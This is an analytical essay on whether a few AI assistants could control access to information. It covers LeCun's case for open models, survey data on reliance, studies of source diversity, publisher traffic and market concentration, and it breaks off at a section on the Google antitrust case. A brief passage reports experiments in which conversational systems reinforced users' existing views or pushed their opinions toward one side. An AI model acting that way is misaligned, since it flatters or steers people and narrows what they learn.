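# Will a few AI assistants become the gatekeepers of nearly all information?

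## Yann LeCun's argument and how far people already rely on AI assistants

An AI assistant is a product, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, that answers questions or does tasks in conversation. Each one runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to produce more text. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, many people have started asking assistants things they would once have typed into a search engine or looked up in a book. If this habit spreads far enough, the makers of a few assistants could become gatekeepers, meaning firms or states that many people must go through to reach information and that can therefore select or frame what they see.

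The computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks this is already under way. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for work on neural networks, and spent more than a decade at Meta, the parent company of Facebook. His position combines four claims, and each could be true or false without the others:

- AI assistants will mediate nearly all access to information.
- A single generated answer gives the assistant's maker editorial power over what people learn.
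- A few firms will supply the assistants that most people use.
- The remedy is open models, which anyone can adapt, or public ones, which public or non-profit bodies fund and govern.

Someone could accept the first three claims and still prefer competition law to open models, or expect assistants to be everywhere but doubt that a few firms will own them.

Search engines, AI search summaries and AI assistants show users different things. A search engine returns a ranked list of links, each with a title and a line or two of text. The company decides the order, but the user picks a page and reads what somebody else wrote. An AI search summary, such as Google's AI Overviews, is an answer generated in response to an ordinary search. It appears above the links or instead of them, and usually includes links to a few of its sources. An AI assistant may show no list at all. It writes a reply from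 what the model learned in training and sometimes from a web search, and the user can then ask a follow-up question or hand over a task.

### The argument, step by step

LeCun gave a full version of the argument on 23 June 2026, in a keynote at the Open Source Week that the United Nations held at its New York headquarters. The United Nations has published a transcript, which software generated and which may contain errors. Richardson (2026), in *UN Open Source Week 2026 Part 1*, an attendee's account, has the same main steps:

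1. Assistants will stand between people and everything digital. LeCun, who was wearing smart glasses at the lectern, expects assistants to hear what their users hear and eventually to see what they see. He compared the future user to a manager with a staff of digital helpers always in tow.
2. No assistant is neutral. "There is no such thing as an unbiased AI system," he told the audience.
3. A handful of companies on the West Coast of the United States and in China make the assistants, and their systems are proprietary, so outsiders cannot take the model and change it.
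4. If all information reaches people through those few systems, then culture, minority languages, the range of political opinion and democracy itself are in danger. People need many different assistants for the same reason they need a varied press.
5. Most countries cannot train a leading model alone. A number of them have the talent to make models that LeCun called good but not great, and people will simply use the best system around.
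6. Countries, universities and companies should therefore train one open model together, which anyone could then adapt to a particular language, public or purpose. (LeCun promotes a project of this kind, Project Tapestry.)

LeCun usually says "open source", but many of the models that people call open are open-weight, which means that anyone can download, run and modify their trained parameters (the numbers that store what a model has learned). Stricter uses of "open source" also require open code and information about the training data.

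LeCun's warning concerns a world in which all of people's information passes through AI assistants. If half the population instead asked an assistant about a third of the things they wanted to know, a slant in the most popular assistant would still matter, as it does with a dominant broadcaster, but people would keep coming across other sources that could correct it. The case for alarm weakens as the share of information that passes through assistants falls, so it is worth finding out how large that share is.

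The comparison with the press is also imperfect. Newspapers have different reporters who find different things, as well as different owners. The assistants in LeCun's plan would share a foundation model, a large model trained at high cost on broad data and used by many products, and would differ only in the adjustments each group makes afterwards. A closer parallel might be a country with hundreds of newspapers that all rewrite copy from one news agency. LeCun's answer is that the shared model would belong to everyone, since each partner would contribute its own cultural material, and that it would grasp all the world's value systems "at least at the basic level". How much variety later adjustments can add to a shared model is an empirical question, and LeCun gave no evidence on it in the keynote.

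Some people would restrict open models because criminals could use them for cyberattacks or biological weapons. LeCun thinks they greatly overstate the danger, and he likened restriction to limiting the printing press in the fifteenth century. He is judging which of two risks is larger, but he gave no estimate of either. A listener who puts the risk of misuse higher than he does can agree with him about bias, concentration and the need for variety, and still reject the open platform.

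### From Meta to the United Nations

LeCun was already making this argument in 2024. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he warned that a small number of companies could control people's whole "information diet" through proprietary systems, and he ranked this concentration of power above every other danger from AI. He said he took the same message to the UN Security Council about eighteen months before the 2026 keynote, so around the end of 2024, but that it "didn't go very far back then".

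At the time, LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta, which had a commercial interest in openness. Meta was releasing its Llama models for others to download. Because it made its money from advertising, giving a model away cost it few sales, while a good free model made it harder for OpenAI and Google to charge for theirs. Outside developers also improved tools that Meta itself used. These interests don't make LeCun's argument wrong, but in 2024 they made it hard for a listener to separate his own convictions from Meta's strategy.

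They have since separated somewhat. LeCun stopped being Meta's chief AI scientist in 2025, according to his biography at ECCV (2026), a computer vision conference, and he now chairs his own company, AMI Labs. He told the UN audience that he had tried and failed to persuade Meta's leadership to take an important part in a jointly trained model. He has kept making the argument without Meta. Meta has retreated. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, a report on LeCun's appearance at the 2026 VivaTech fair in Paris, describes the company as having "clammed up" and Chinese laboratories as leading in open models.

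That creates a difficulty for LeCun, or really two. Llama's history suggests that a supply of open models can dry up when one company changes its mind, which is a reason to want a platform with many owners. But if the best open models are Chinese, then some of the Chinese developers he lists among the would-be gatekeepers are also the ones giving their models away. His picture of a closed American and Chinese duopoly fits 2026 less well than it might have. (He isn't free of interested company now, either. Nvidia, AMD and Intel, which he named among Tapestry's participants, sell more chips when more groups train models.)

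### The comparison with Linux

LeCun believes that open models will win in any case, because open software has won before. In the late 1990s, he told the UN audience, anyone who wanted to start an internet service had to buy machines from Sun Microsystems, Dell or Hewlett-Packard and run proprietary operating systems on them. In the early 2000s, companies switched to cheap standard hardware and open-source software, above all Linux, an operating system whose code anyone may read, change and use for free. Most phones other than the iPhone now run an open-source operating system too, and so do the towers they connect to. LeCun argued that customers prefer open platforms because they are cheaper, more secure and easier to run locally, and he called the same outcome in AI inevitable.

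This is roughly right as a history of servers, but not of the services companies ran on them. Google and Facebook also used Linux. Free infrastructure made it cheap for anybody to start a search engine or a social network, but a few companies still came to dominate both, because users, data and advertisers tend to gather where there are already plenty of them. *Publishing trends for 2026* (Tobitt, 2026) reported in June that technology platforms had overtaken publishers as a source of news worldwide. The precedent therefore supports a narrower prediction than LeCun's, which is that open software may well take over the infrastructure users never see while a few companies keep control of the services they use every day.

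A decent reply is that an operating system doesn't affect what a newspaper's website says, whereas a language model shapes every sentence of an assistant's answer. Opening the model therefore opens the part where the bias sits, and opening Linux did nothing comparable. I would count this as a real point for LeCun's side, except that people must still hear about the alternative assistant and bother to switch.

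Leading language models also differ from Linux in cost. Linux's early contributors could write it in their spare time on their own computers. Nobody trains a leading language model that way, and LeCun himself stressed the enormous computing power and memory that such models need. He proposes to meet that need by pooling many partners' machines, which will work only if governments and companies pay for it.

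### How many people ask assistants, and for what

Pollsters can partly check the claim that assistants will mediate nearly everything. The fullest international figures come from *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2026), a study for the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford. Between 14 August and 28 September 2026, YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people online in each of nine countries: the United States, Britain, France, Japan, Australia, Argentina and three Nordic countries (Norway, Denmark and Finland). Only six of these countries were in all three yearly surveys, so comparisons over time exclude Australia, Finland and Norway. The table covers those six, and some of the earlier figures come from the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025).

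| Share of respondents in the six countries | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use an assistant at least weekly | 18% | 34% | 51% |
| Use one daily | 7% | 16% | 28% |
| Used AI to get information in the last week | 11% | 24% | 38% |
| Use AI for news | 3% | 6% | 9% |

The share of people using AI to get information rose by thirteen percentage points in one year and fourteen in the next, with no sign yet of levelling off. The share using it for news rose by three points each year. At that pace, it would take until about 2040 for half the population to use AI for news. Three data points are too few for a reliable projection that far ahead, but the use of AI for information is clearly growing much faster than its use for news.

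"Getting information" from AI looks a lot like search. In the six countries, 24% had used AI to research a topic, 20% to get advice and 18% to answer factual questions (Simon, 2026, *AI is becoming an information gateway*). People who use AI for information also report using other sources less, and the drop is larger for search engines than for news. This is about the best support in the survey for LeCun's premise, since it suggests that assistants are replacing an older way of finding information and not just adding to it.

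People say they use AI more for convenience than for accuracy. When asked why they use it, 64% chose faster and easier answers, 56% chose the chance to interact in ordinary language, and only 21% said it gives them more reliable information than other sources. Still, across all nine countries, 75% of those who used AI for factual questions trusted the answers, as did 72% of those who used it for news. In the United States, Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, found that 57% of people who ever get news from assistants come across inaccurate information there at least sometimes. Many people evidently notice mistakes and keep using assistants, so errors alone probably won't stop the growth in use.

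More people see generated answers they didn't ask for than use an assistant. Simon puts the share who saw or engaged with an AI search summary in the past week at 57% "across countries", slightly above the share who use an assistant weekly in the six countries. American figures are higher, partly because the question is looser. Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, found in August 2026 that 77% of adults come across the summaries at least sometimes, and that 59% do so often or extremely often, up from 45% a year earlier. LeCun describes a personal assistant that people choose and wear, but most people so far have a paragraph that their search engine shows them. Someone who has never opened ChatGPT may read generated answers every day, often from the company whose search engine they already used to find things on the web.

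Most respondents in the nine countries do not yet have a staff of digital helpers. In the past week, 67% had not used an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with some independence. Another 13% had only tried one as an experiment, and 14% had used one for a real task.

### News, where reliance is still low

For LeCun's worry about democracy, news matters more than recipes or spreadsheet formulas, and assistants remain a minor source of news. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) puts weekly use of assistants for news at 10%, up from 7% in 2025, and only 1% call AI their main source. It is a chapter of the yearly Digital News Report, which covers many more countries than the nine-country survey. Users tend to be young and already keen on news. Among the most intensive news consumers, 18% use assistants for news, compared with 7% of people who get news once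 a day.

Among people who get news from AI assistants, 42% ask follow-up questions about a story, 35% ask for the latest news, and 33% ask the assistant to assess whether a news source is reliable. The last group is asking the assistant to judge sources that might otherwise correct it, so these users could matter more than their small number suggests.

The same survey complicates the finding that trust has little to do with use. It found that 44% of people who use assistants trust news from them, compared with 17% of everyone else. Use is also higher in countries where trust is higher. Perhaps distrust keeps some people away while convenience attracts the rest, or perhaps people come to trust assistants by using them. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between these explanations.

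The chapter reports that across 27 markets, 4% of respondents said they always or often click through from an assistant to the original news source, compared with 19% from search engines and 17% from social media. These percentages include people who never use an assistant for news. Only 9% of respondents do, so roughly four in nine of those users say they click through regularly. These answers are self-reported and may reflect faulty memory or how people like to present themselves. *Google users are less likely to click on links* (Lieb, 2025) found fewer clicks to other websites when an AI search summary appeared.

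The latest American numbers, from the Pew Research Center, show a similar pattern. Haner reports that in August 2026, 15% of adults got news from assistants at least sometimes, up from 9% in 2025, while 65% never did and 1% preferred assistants to other ways of getting news. Search engines are still far ahead. Reed (2026) found in *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News* that seven in ten adults get news from them at least sometimes. Van Green (2026) reports in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* that in October, a few weeks before the midterm elections, only 8% of adults told Pew they were using assistants for information about the vote.

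The numbers are much larger for general use. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February survey, found that 49% of adults use assistants, 24% of them every day, and that 42% use them to search for information.

 The daily figure is a share of all adults, so about half of the people who use assistants at all use them daily.

### What the surveys leave out

Small changes to a question can change these numbers a lot. In the February survey, 13% of American adults said they ever use assistants to get news. In August, when Pew offered the choices "often", "sometimes", "rarely" and "never", 35% picked something other than "never". Six months of growth can't explain the gap, because 25% had already done so on the same scale in 2025. People seem unsure what counts as getting news from an assistant, and they are probably at least as unsure what counts as getting information.

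The larger problem is that LeCun's premise concerns a share of information, while all these figures are shares of people. A weekly user may ask one question a week or fifty a day. The surveys also don't measure the total amount of information people take in. Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026* (2026) mentions that people spend four to five hours a day on their smartphones, but none of the surveys measures how much of what they read or watch in that time comes from a language model. People also get information from television, work, school and conversation. An assistant could therefore reach half the population every week and still provide only a small part of what that population learns.

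The figures could also understate how much people rely on assistants. If a reporter researches an article with an assistant, or a friend passes on something ChatGPT told her, respondents would name the newspaper or the friend as their source. Some people also don't recognise generated text. In Eddy's survey, 9% of Americans weren't sure how often they meet AI search summaries, and Eddy notes that the rise since 2025 may partly reflect people noticing them more. The choice of countries adds to the uncertainty, because most of the nine are rich, while the growth in news use came largely from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America, along with southern and eastern Europe.

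LeCun is mostly making a forecast about glasses that few people wear yet, so no survey from 2026 can refute it. But he also told the UN audience that people with a question are already, "to a large extent," asking an assistant instead of going to a primary source. In the six countries with the longest record, 62% of respondents had not used AI to get information in the previous week.

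## What is lost or gained when one answer replaces a list of sources

LeCun's second claim is that a single generated answer gives its maker an editor's power over what people learn. The best-known academic version of that worry, *Situating Search* (2022), by the information scientist Chirag Shah and the linguist Emily Bender, both at the University of Washington, predates ChatGPT. It responded to proposals from Google for a search engine that would answer questions the way an expert does, instead of pointing people to documents.

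Shah and Bender object that finding a fact is only one part of searching. People often start out not knowing what to ask. They learn a subject's vocabulary from the results, see that there are several kinds of answer, and judge each one partly by who published it. Shah and Bender imagine someone at risk of eviction who wants to know who can help. The matching pages come from state and local governments, religious and secular charities, and predatory companies. A list shows her that all of these exist. A generated paragraph may draw on any mixture of them, and she never finds out what the alternatives were.

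### The advice nurse

In the most detailed example, a woman in the United States wants the number of a nurse she can call at any hour. She doesn't know that each nurse line serves only a certain hospital's patients or a certain insurance plan's members.

A librarian experienced with such requests would ask about her insurance. A search engine would return several pages whose addresses and titles named different hospitals and insurers, so she might at least realize that the phone numbers aren't interchangeable. Shah and Bender predicted that a language model would probably give her one number. The pages it learned from often tell "you" to call day or night but rarely explain who "you" is.

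Something like this happened to Bender. According to UW News, the university's news service, a friend who needed medical attention in March 2020 was afraid of catching Covid-19 in an emergency room. Bender searched Google for an advice nurse, saw snippets from several websites, chose the number of a reputable institution and passed it on. After a long time on hold, the friend reached a nurse who couldn't help because the friend had the wrong plan. Bender thinks plain links would have made the different plans obvious. She may be right, but the story only partly supports the argument, because she did see more than one source and judge them by reputation, and she still missed that the nurse's help depended on the friend's plan.

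Shah and Bender also wrote that a program able to stand in for the librarian would need "science-fiction level advances in technology". That claim has not held up well, since assistants can now ask a user which insurer she has, and she can ask them whether there is a catch. Their objection still applies when an assistant fails to recognise that a condition is missing, because a user who has never heard of the condition can't detect the failure.

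In their follow-up, *Envisioning Information Access Systems* (2024), Shah and Bender defend what they call friction, a small effort that gives people the chance to question what they are reading and revise their search. They allow that a chatbot may suit someone trying to remember the name of a film, since an ordinary search will confirm the answer. They also cite a study of 89 adults in which friction hindered participants with low health literacy. Of these participants, 33% found a suitable clinical trial when a conversational program guided their search, and none did with a search engine alone.

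### Wrong answers and incomplete ones

Critics of generated answers often mix two complaints, one of which is that the answers may be false. In October 2021, Google displayed a list from a University of Utah page about seizures as advice, leaving out the words "Do not" that came before it. For language models, *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) cites a 2025 audit of medical answers in which about 30% of a top system's claims had no support in the sources the system cited. This complaint becomes weaker as models improve, although they also have to find the right pages. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* describes tests of six models with web search and identifies finding the relevant reports as their greatest weakness on news questions.

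The other complaint applies to correct answers. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* argues that a system can narrow people's access to knowledge without making any errors, if it keeps giving one framing or explanation where several are valid. For example, an assistant might correctly send every tenant to the city housing office but leave out the tenants' union. A better model might mention both, but its maker's choices would still influence which options appear, and the tenant wouldn't see what was missing.

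A search engine also chooses which pages come first, and Shah and Bender themselves call existing search insufficient because people who spread misinformation can manipulate the results. Shah told UW News that most people who "do their own research" type in keywords and click on whatever confirms their biases. A list gives people a choice among sources, but they may not use it often.

### What people do with a list

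Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, have the best evidence on this. In January and February 2026 they had 1,065 Americans install an extension for the Chrome browser on their desktop computers and keep it for two weeks. Chance decided what each person saw. One group used Google as normal. For another, the extension silently removed the AI search summaries and moved the links up to fill the space. (It sent a third group to AI Mode, Google's conversational search, but many of them dropped out or tried to get around it.)

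About 42% of searches triggered a summary. On those searches, people who saw the summary clicked on an average of 0.38 ordinary results, and people whose summary had been removed clicked on 0.61. The summaries therefore cut clicks by 38%, or by 39.8% in a June revision reported by the trade publication PPC Land. The two groups behaved alike on searches that triggered no summary.

Even with no summary, people opened an average of only 0.61 ordinary results per search, which matters as much as the 38%. The clicks that came back went mostly to the top three results. Some people surely compared several pages, but that can't have been typical. So the usual alternative to reading a generated answer is glancing at the results and perhaps opening one page.

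Shah and Bender could reply that a list informs even people who never click, because they can still read the names of the organisations. They would be right, and so their objection applies more strongly to assistants that show no list than to Google's summaries, which normally leave the links underneath.

Generated answers usually contain links too, but few people follow them. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) cites Pew's 2025 analysis of Google searches, in which people clicked on a source inside the AI summary in only 1% of visits. Aral and colleagues describe a large experiment in which links made people trust an answer more, even when the links were wrong or invented. Links can help a careful reader check an answer, but for everyone else they may mainly make it look more reliable.

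Agarwal and Sen found that removing the summaries, which are meant to save effort, did not change how easy people thought it was to find information or how they rated the results. Aral and colleagues, however, report two randomized experiments in which search tools built on language models halved the time people needed for a task. People were about as accurate as with ordinary search when the model was right, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong.

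### How varied the sources and claims are

Huang and colleagues tested several systems on 11,000 questions that people had typed into Google around 2018. The systems included ordinary Google search, Google's AI Overviews, and GPT-4o mini (a small OpenAI model) with web search turned on. Google showed an AI Overview for 58% of the questions.

| | Google links | AI Overviews | GPT-4o mini with search |
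|---|---|---|---|
| Typical number of sources | 9–10 | 7 | 3 |
| Questions for which Wikipedia appears | 81% | 28% | 49% |
| Share of citations to social media and forums | 13.4% | 8.5% | 0.1% |
| Share of citations to reference works | about 10% | about 10% | 27.3% |

The model with search cites fewer sources and relies more on reference works, which many people would approve of. The hundred sites it cites most overlap by only about a quarter with the hundred that appear most in Google's links, compared with 68% for AI Overviews. A person who uses both Google and an assistant could therefore see a wider range of sites than someone who uses either alone.

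For a smaller set of 1,100 questions per system, Huang and colleagues split each answer into single factual statements and estimated how far each cited source supported them. In AI Overviews, forum and social media sources supported the text 22 percentage points less than other cited sources did, and Wikipedia supported it about five points more. The citations therefore suggest that the text draws on a wider range of sources than it does. Leaving out forum material could be sensible, since a thread may add nothing reliable, and the method can't be used to distinguish neglect from good judgement. All the results come from one location and one point in time, and GPT-4o mini was far from the best model even then.

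Aral and colleagues ran a much larger study, putting about 11,400 English-language queries through Google as if from 243 countries and territories and collecting 2.8 million results in 2024 and 2025. They measured how much the sentences in each AI Overview differed in meaning, and did the same for the snippets on the first page of ordinary results. The overviews were less varied in every subject. Because this might have reflected each overview's single voice, they had a program paraphrase a quarter of the material in a uniform way, and the gap grew.

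The comparison still has a problem, because ten snippets from ten pages, each written for its own purpose, will range more widely than a paragraph written to answer a question, even if the paragraph covers every serious position. The finding about links is easier to interpret. Overviews linked more often to the thousand most visited websites and less often to all the others, including those outside the top million.

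Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, counted claims. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, using 200 differently worded requests for each, and split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims. They then grouped claims that meant the same thing and scored each model with a measure that ecologists use for the variety of species:

$$D = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

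Here $p_i$ is the share of all claims in group $i$. The score is an effective number of different claims. A model that makes four claims equally often scores 4. If it makes one of them 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, it scores about 1.2, because people would nearly always hear the same claim.

In most model families, newer versions scored higher for variety, which counts against the common belief that models are becoming more alike in what they tell people. But none matched web search. The top 40 Google results for each topic averaged 3,110, while the best model, GPT-5, averaged 2,621, about 16% lower. (Wright and colleagues report the same gap as search being 18.7% more varied.) Larger models scored lower than small ones. Giving models web pages to draw on closed about 30% of the average gap between a model working from memory and the search results. The newest models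 in the study date from 2025, so the gap may be smaller now if the trend has continued.

Wright and colleagues measured variety across a group. They compared what a whole population could learn by asking a model in 200 ways with what it could learn by reading 40 web pages per topic, though no single person does either. Someone who reads one long answer may well encounter more claims than someone who opens only the top link, but they didn't test that. Their result is relevant to a society in which everybody asks the same model, which is the case LeCun worries about.

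Unlike a list of English links, an assistant can explain an English source to someone who reads only Swahili. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Google researchers Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) expect future systems to widen access to specialised knowledge and adapt lessons to each learner, but warn that people's own skills may decay.

An assistant's answers may still reflect the English-speaking world's version. For eight countries, Wright and colleagues compared models' claims about local people and events with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The claims reflected the English articles significantly more in five countries, and they did not reflect the local-language articles more in any of the eight. The researchers asked their questions in English, so users who ask in their own language might get different answers. Those answers may also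 be worse. *Epistemic Subordination* (Abiri and Towfigh, 2026) reports that the best models are much less accurate in several African languages than in English, though its main text and a footnote give different sizes for the gap.

### Whether people end up thinking alike

Even if AI assistants give varied answers, their users won't necessarily hold varied opinions. The experimental evidence on people is more limited than that on models. Aral and colleagues summarise experiments in which people using conversational search asked for and read a narrower range of views than people using a page of ordinary results. When the conversational system expressed an opinion, it tended to reinforce users' existing views.

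These experiments measured individuals, so their result doesn't imply that a population becomes more uniform. If an assistant agrees with everybody, each person's reading narrows while the disagreements between people remain or even harden. That would be bad for democracy in a different way from the one LeCun describes.

Wright and colleagues also cite two experiments on writing. Jakesch and colleagues found in 2023 that people who wrote with a model set to favour one side of a question moved towards that side themselves. This was also a change in individuals, but if one assistant with one slant served millions of people, it would push them all in the same direction. Anderson, Shah and Kreminski found in 2024 that different people's creative ideas were more alike when they worked with ChatGPT than with another creativity aid. Both experiments used older models and short tasks, so neither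 shows whether years of use would make a culture more uniform.

### What happens to the people who publish the sources

A generated answer depends on pages that other people wrote, often hoping to attract visitors. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, publishes monthly counts of how many readers reach each article from search engines. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, used these counts to estimate how AI Overviews affected Wikipedia's traffic after Google turned them on for all American users in May 2024. Google search in Germany and France did not show the overviews by default in 2024, so the German and French editions show roughly what would have happened without them.

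Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan matched about 500,000 articles that exist in both English and German. Average monthly search visits per English article fell 15.7%, from 4,222 before the change to 3,559 in the eight months from May. Visits to the German versions fell 10.8%. English traffic was therefore 5.45% lower than if it had fallen at the German rate. The comparison with French gives 4.82%. They estimate the loss at around 100 million visits a month.

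Most of the drop had other causes, possibly including the season. But only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, and many searches there showed no overview, so the effect on searches that showed one must have been larger than 5%. Overviews have since become more common, appearing for 42% of Aral and colleagues' queries in the United States in 2024 and 67% in 2025.

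Commercial publishers report far bigger losses. According to UCLA Anderson Review, Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and the company cut 21% of its staff. Vox Media blamed the "decimation of search traffic" when it began selling parts of its business in May 2026. AI Overviews can't explain all of this, since they launched in the United States two years into Business Insider's three-year decline.

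Google argues, according to Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, that overviews make searching easier, send people to helpful pages and may lead them to search more, which could increase traffic overall. But Agarwal and Sen found that people who saw overviews made no more searches than people who didn't, so extra searches didn't make up for the lost clicks, at least within two weeks. Clicks on advertisements didn't fall, so the loss fell on publishers rather than Google. British competition authorities have suggested letting publishers opt out of the summaries.

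Aral and colleagues cite estimates that AI platforms send publishers more traffic than they used to, but not enough to make up for the visits lost when searches end on Google's own page. This fits the Reuters Institute's finding that far fewer people regularly click through to news from assistants than from search engines.

If the visits don't return, the supply of new material could shrink. Publishers pay reporters out of advertising and subscriptions, which both depend on readers visiting. Wikipedia sells no advertising, but it needs some of its readers to become editors and donors. *Risks of using “generative AI” for information access* (Bender, 2024) lists lost income and lost motivation among the reasons why good sources might disappear. Assistants and everyone else would then have less to draw on.

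So far, there is more evidence that websites are losing visits than that people are writing less for them, and the effect on writing differs by site. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study in which comments on Reddit increased after AI Overviews arrived, perhaps because the overviews cite Reddit so often. They also cite research showing that people posted fewer questions on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers, after ChatGPT came out. A programmer who asks ChatGPT instead may get a good answer, but the next person with the same problem can't find it because the conversation is private.

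## Whether competition will stop a few firms from controlling access

An assistant's maker has less power over what people learn if they can easily ask a different assistant. LeCun's third claim is that a few firms will supply nearly all assistants. The economics of the business give some support both to that forecast and to the view that rivals will keep appearing.

### Why a few firms might win

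In *Concentrating Intelligence*, the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra describe fierce competition among the leading AI developers, but they think economies of scale could eventually leave the market with very few of them. A developer pays to train a model once, no matter how many people use it, so a firm with a hundred million users spends far less per user on training than a firm with one million. Korinek and Vipra also worry about firms that own several stages of the business, such as the cloud computing as well as the model.

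In a 2025 essay for ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication on competition, Mihir Kshirsagar put the cost of training a leading model at between $100 million and $1 billion. Answering people's questions also costs a lot, and startups without data centres have to rent computing from companies like Microsoft and Google, which sell their own assistants.

He then lists advantages that a better model might not overcome. The biggest is probably the default, meaning the search engine or assistant that a device or browser uses unless the user changes it. According to evidence at Google's antitrust trial, 95% of users never change it. Google can put Gemini in the address bar of its Chrome browser, whereas an independent firm has to persuade people to install an app and remember to open it. Google also handles billions of searches a day, and it can use what people click or search for next to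 learn whether an answer satisfied them. When it negotiates with publishers over their content, it can offer visitors as well as money.

Gemini can also search a user's email, calendar and files, so people who leave it lose more than a way to search the web. Years of stored conversations would make switching harder too, because a new assistant would start without any record of the user's health, job or unfinished projects.

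ChatGPT is the obvious counterexample, because it reached a billion monthly users even though OpenAI had no phone, browser or search engine to promote it. Kshirsagar replies that Microsoft's money and data centres made this possible. They surely helped, but Google spent about three years behind OpenAI despite having nearly every advantage on his list.

### Why rivals might keep them in check

The opposite view is that language models are becoming a commodity, with products so similar that buyers choose by price. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), a marketing firm's summary, reports that prices are still falling. In October OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra at $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens (a token is a short word or a piece of one). Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 costs a tenth as much.

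Those are prices for developers, and most ordinary users never see them. But cheap models let a small company offer an assistant without training a model itself. Open-weight models have the further advantage that the original developer can't take them back. Kshirsagar accepts that open models could lower barriers to entry, but he points out that the small company must still pay for computing and that its assistant still won't be the default on anybody's phone.

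Switching is also fairly easy for now. *Beyond Search* (Firullo, 2026) found that about 40% of the assistant users in one study sample used more than one. In early 2026, many Americans seem to have changed assistants for political reasons, after OpenAI made an agreement with the US Department of War and Anthropic declined to work with it. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) reports that removals of the ChatGPT app peaked at about 200% above their average, and that Claude had more downloads than ChatGPT for five days in March. Claude's share of the American market rose from 4.4% to nearly 14% in the year to May. This is encouraging for anyone worried about editorial power, because it suggests that people will leave an assistant when they dislike how its maker behaves.

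Gemini's growth is less encouraging. Huang credits much of it to Android, Google's operating system for phones, and to Google's other services. Claude grew partly because people decided to leave the market leader, while Gemini had the advantage of already being on their phones. Gemini also became a much better model in late 2025, so it's hard to say how much Android helped. Easy switching may not last, either. MediaPost's *OpenAI Loyalty Settles In, Reshapes Advertising, Marketing Funnel* (2026) reported in September that many consumers were settling into routines with a preferred chatbot.

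### How large the leader is

Estimates of ChatGPT's market share in 2026 range from less than half to more than four-fifths. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) gives the high figure, from the marketing agency Graphite, which counts each visit to an assistant's website or use of its app as a session. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026), published in June, counts people instead and shows ChatGPT's share falling below 50% for the first time in March. TechRadar's *The end of the AI honeymoon* (2026) gives Sensor Tower's market-share estimates for May. Momentic counts only website visits.

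| What the estimate counts | Month in 2026 | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website and app sessions, six assistants (EconoTimes) | September | over 81% | under 10% |
| Website visits, seven assistants (Momentic) | October | 56.6% | 24.7% |
| People using the website or app (TechRadar) | May | 46.4% | 27.7% |

Someone who opens ChatGPT ten times a day and Gemini once a week counts as one user of each, but adds seventy sessions a week to ChatGPT's total and one to Gemini's. Huang's figures suggest that such people are common. The average ChatGPT user spends about 215 minutes a month with it, compared with 100 for Gemini and 120 for Claude. Multiplying those minutes by each assistant's share of users gives ChatGPT roughly 71% of the time people spend with the three.

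The website figures count only visits to websites, so they miss AI use in mobile apps. Graphite's *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think* estimated that 83% of AI use worldwide happens in those apps.

Sessions are probably the better measure of how much information passes through one company, while users are the better measure of how many people already know an alternative. None of the three measures includes AI Overviews.

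Competition authorities often summarise shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the firms in a market:

$$H = \sum_i s_i^2$$

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of each firm's percentage share, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Under the merger guidelines that the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission issued in 2023, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. The two estimates of ChatGPT's share are far apart, but either one puts the market over that line even without counting its rivals. A share of 81% contributes 6,561 points, and Sensor Tower's May figure of 49% contributes 2,401. Adding Gemini and Claude brings the Sensor Tower total to about 3,026.

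That category is broad, however. Five equal firms would score 2,000, but most people wouldn't think a country with five equally popular newspapers, each with its own editor, lacked choice.

The result changes more when search engines count as part of the same market. Graphite measured this combined market for late 2025. It grouped Google's search engine with Gemini and counted assistant use only when people were asking for information or advice, which is roughly half of all use. Google had 71% of the total worldwide and ChatGPT had 20%. Those two shares contribute 5,441 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, so the market is still highly concentrated, but with Google as the dominant firm. In 2023, Google's share was 89%, which alone contributes 7,921 points.

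Whether assistants and search engines belong in one market depends on whether people use assistants instead of search engines or as well as them. Graphite found no fall in visits to search engines, and EMARKETER's *Google and ChatGPT's shared audience lets AI influence discovery without unseating search* (2026) reports a 95% overlap between users of ChatGPT and Google. But people who use AI for information told the Reuters Institute's pollsters that they search less. According to Southern's *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison* (2026), the report's latest update says it can no longer reliably compare AI with search engines.

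### United States v. Google

In the largest antitrust case on access to information, an American judge had to decide how far assistants compete with search. The Justice Department and eleven states sued Google in October 2020. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta of the federal district court in Washington ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search and in search text advertising.

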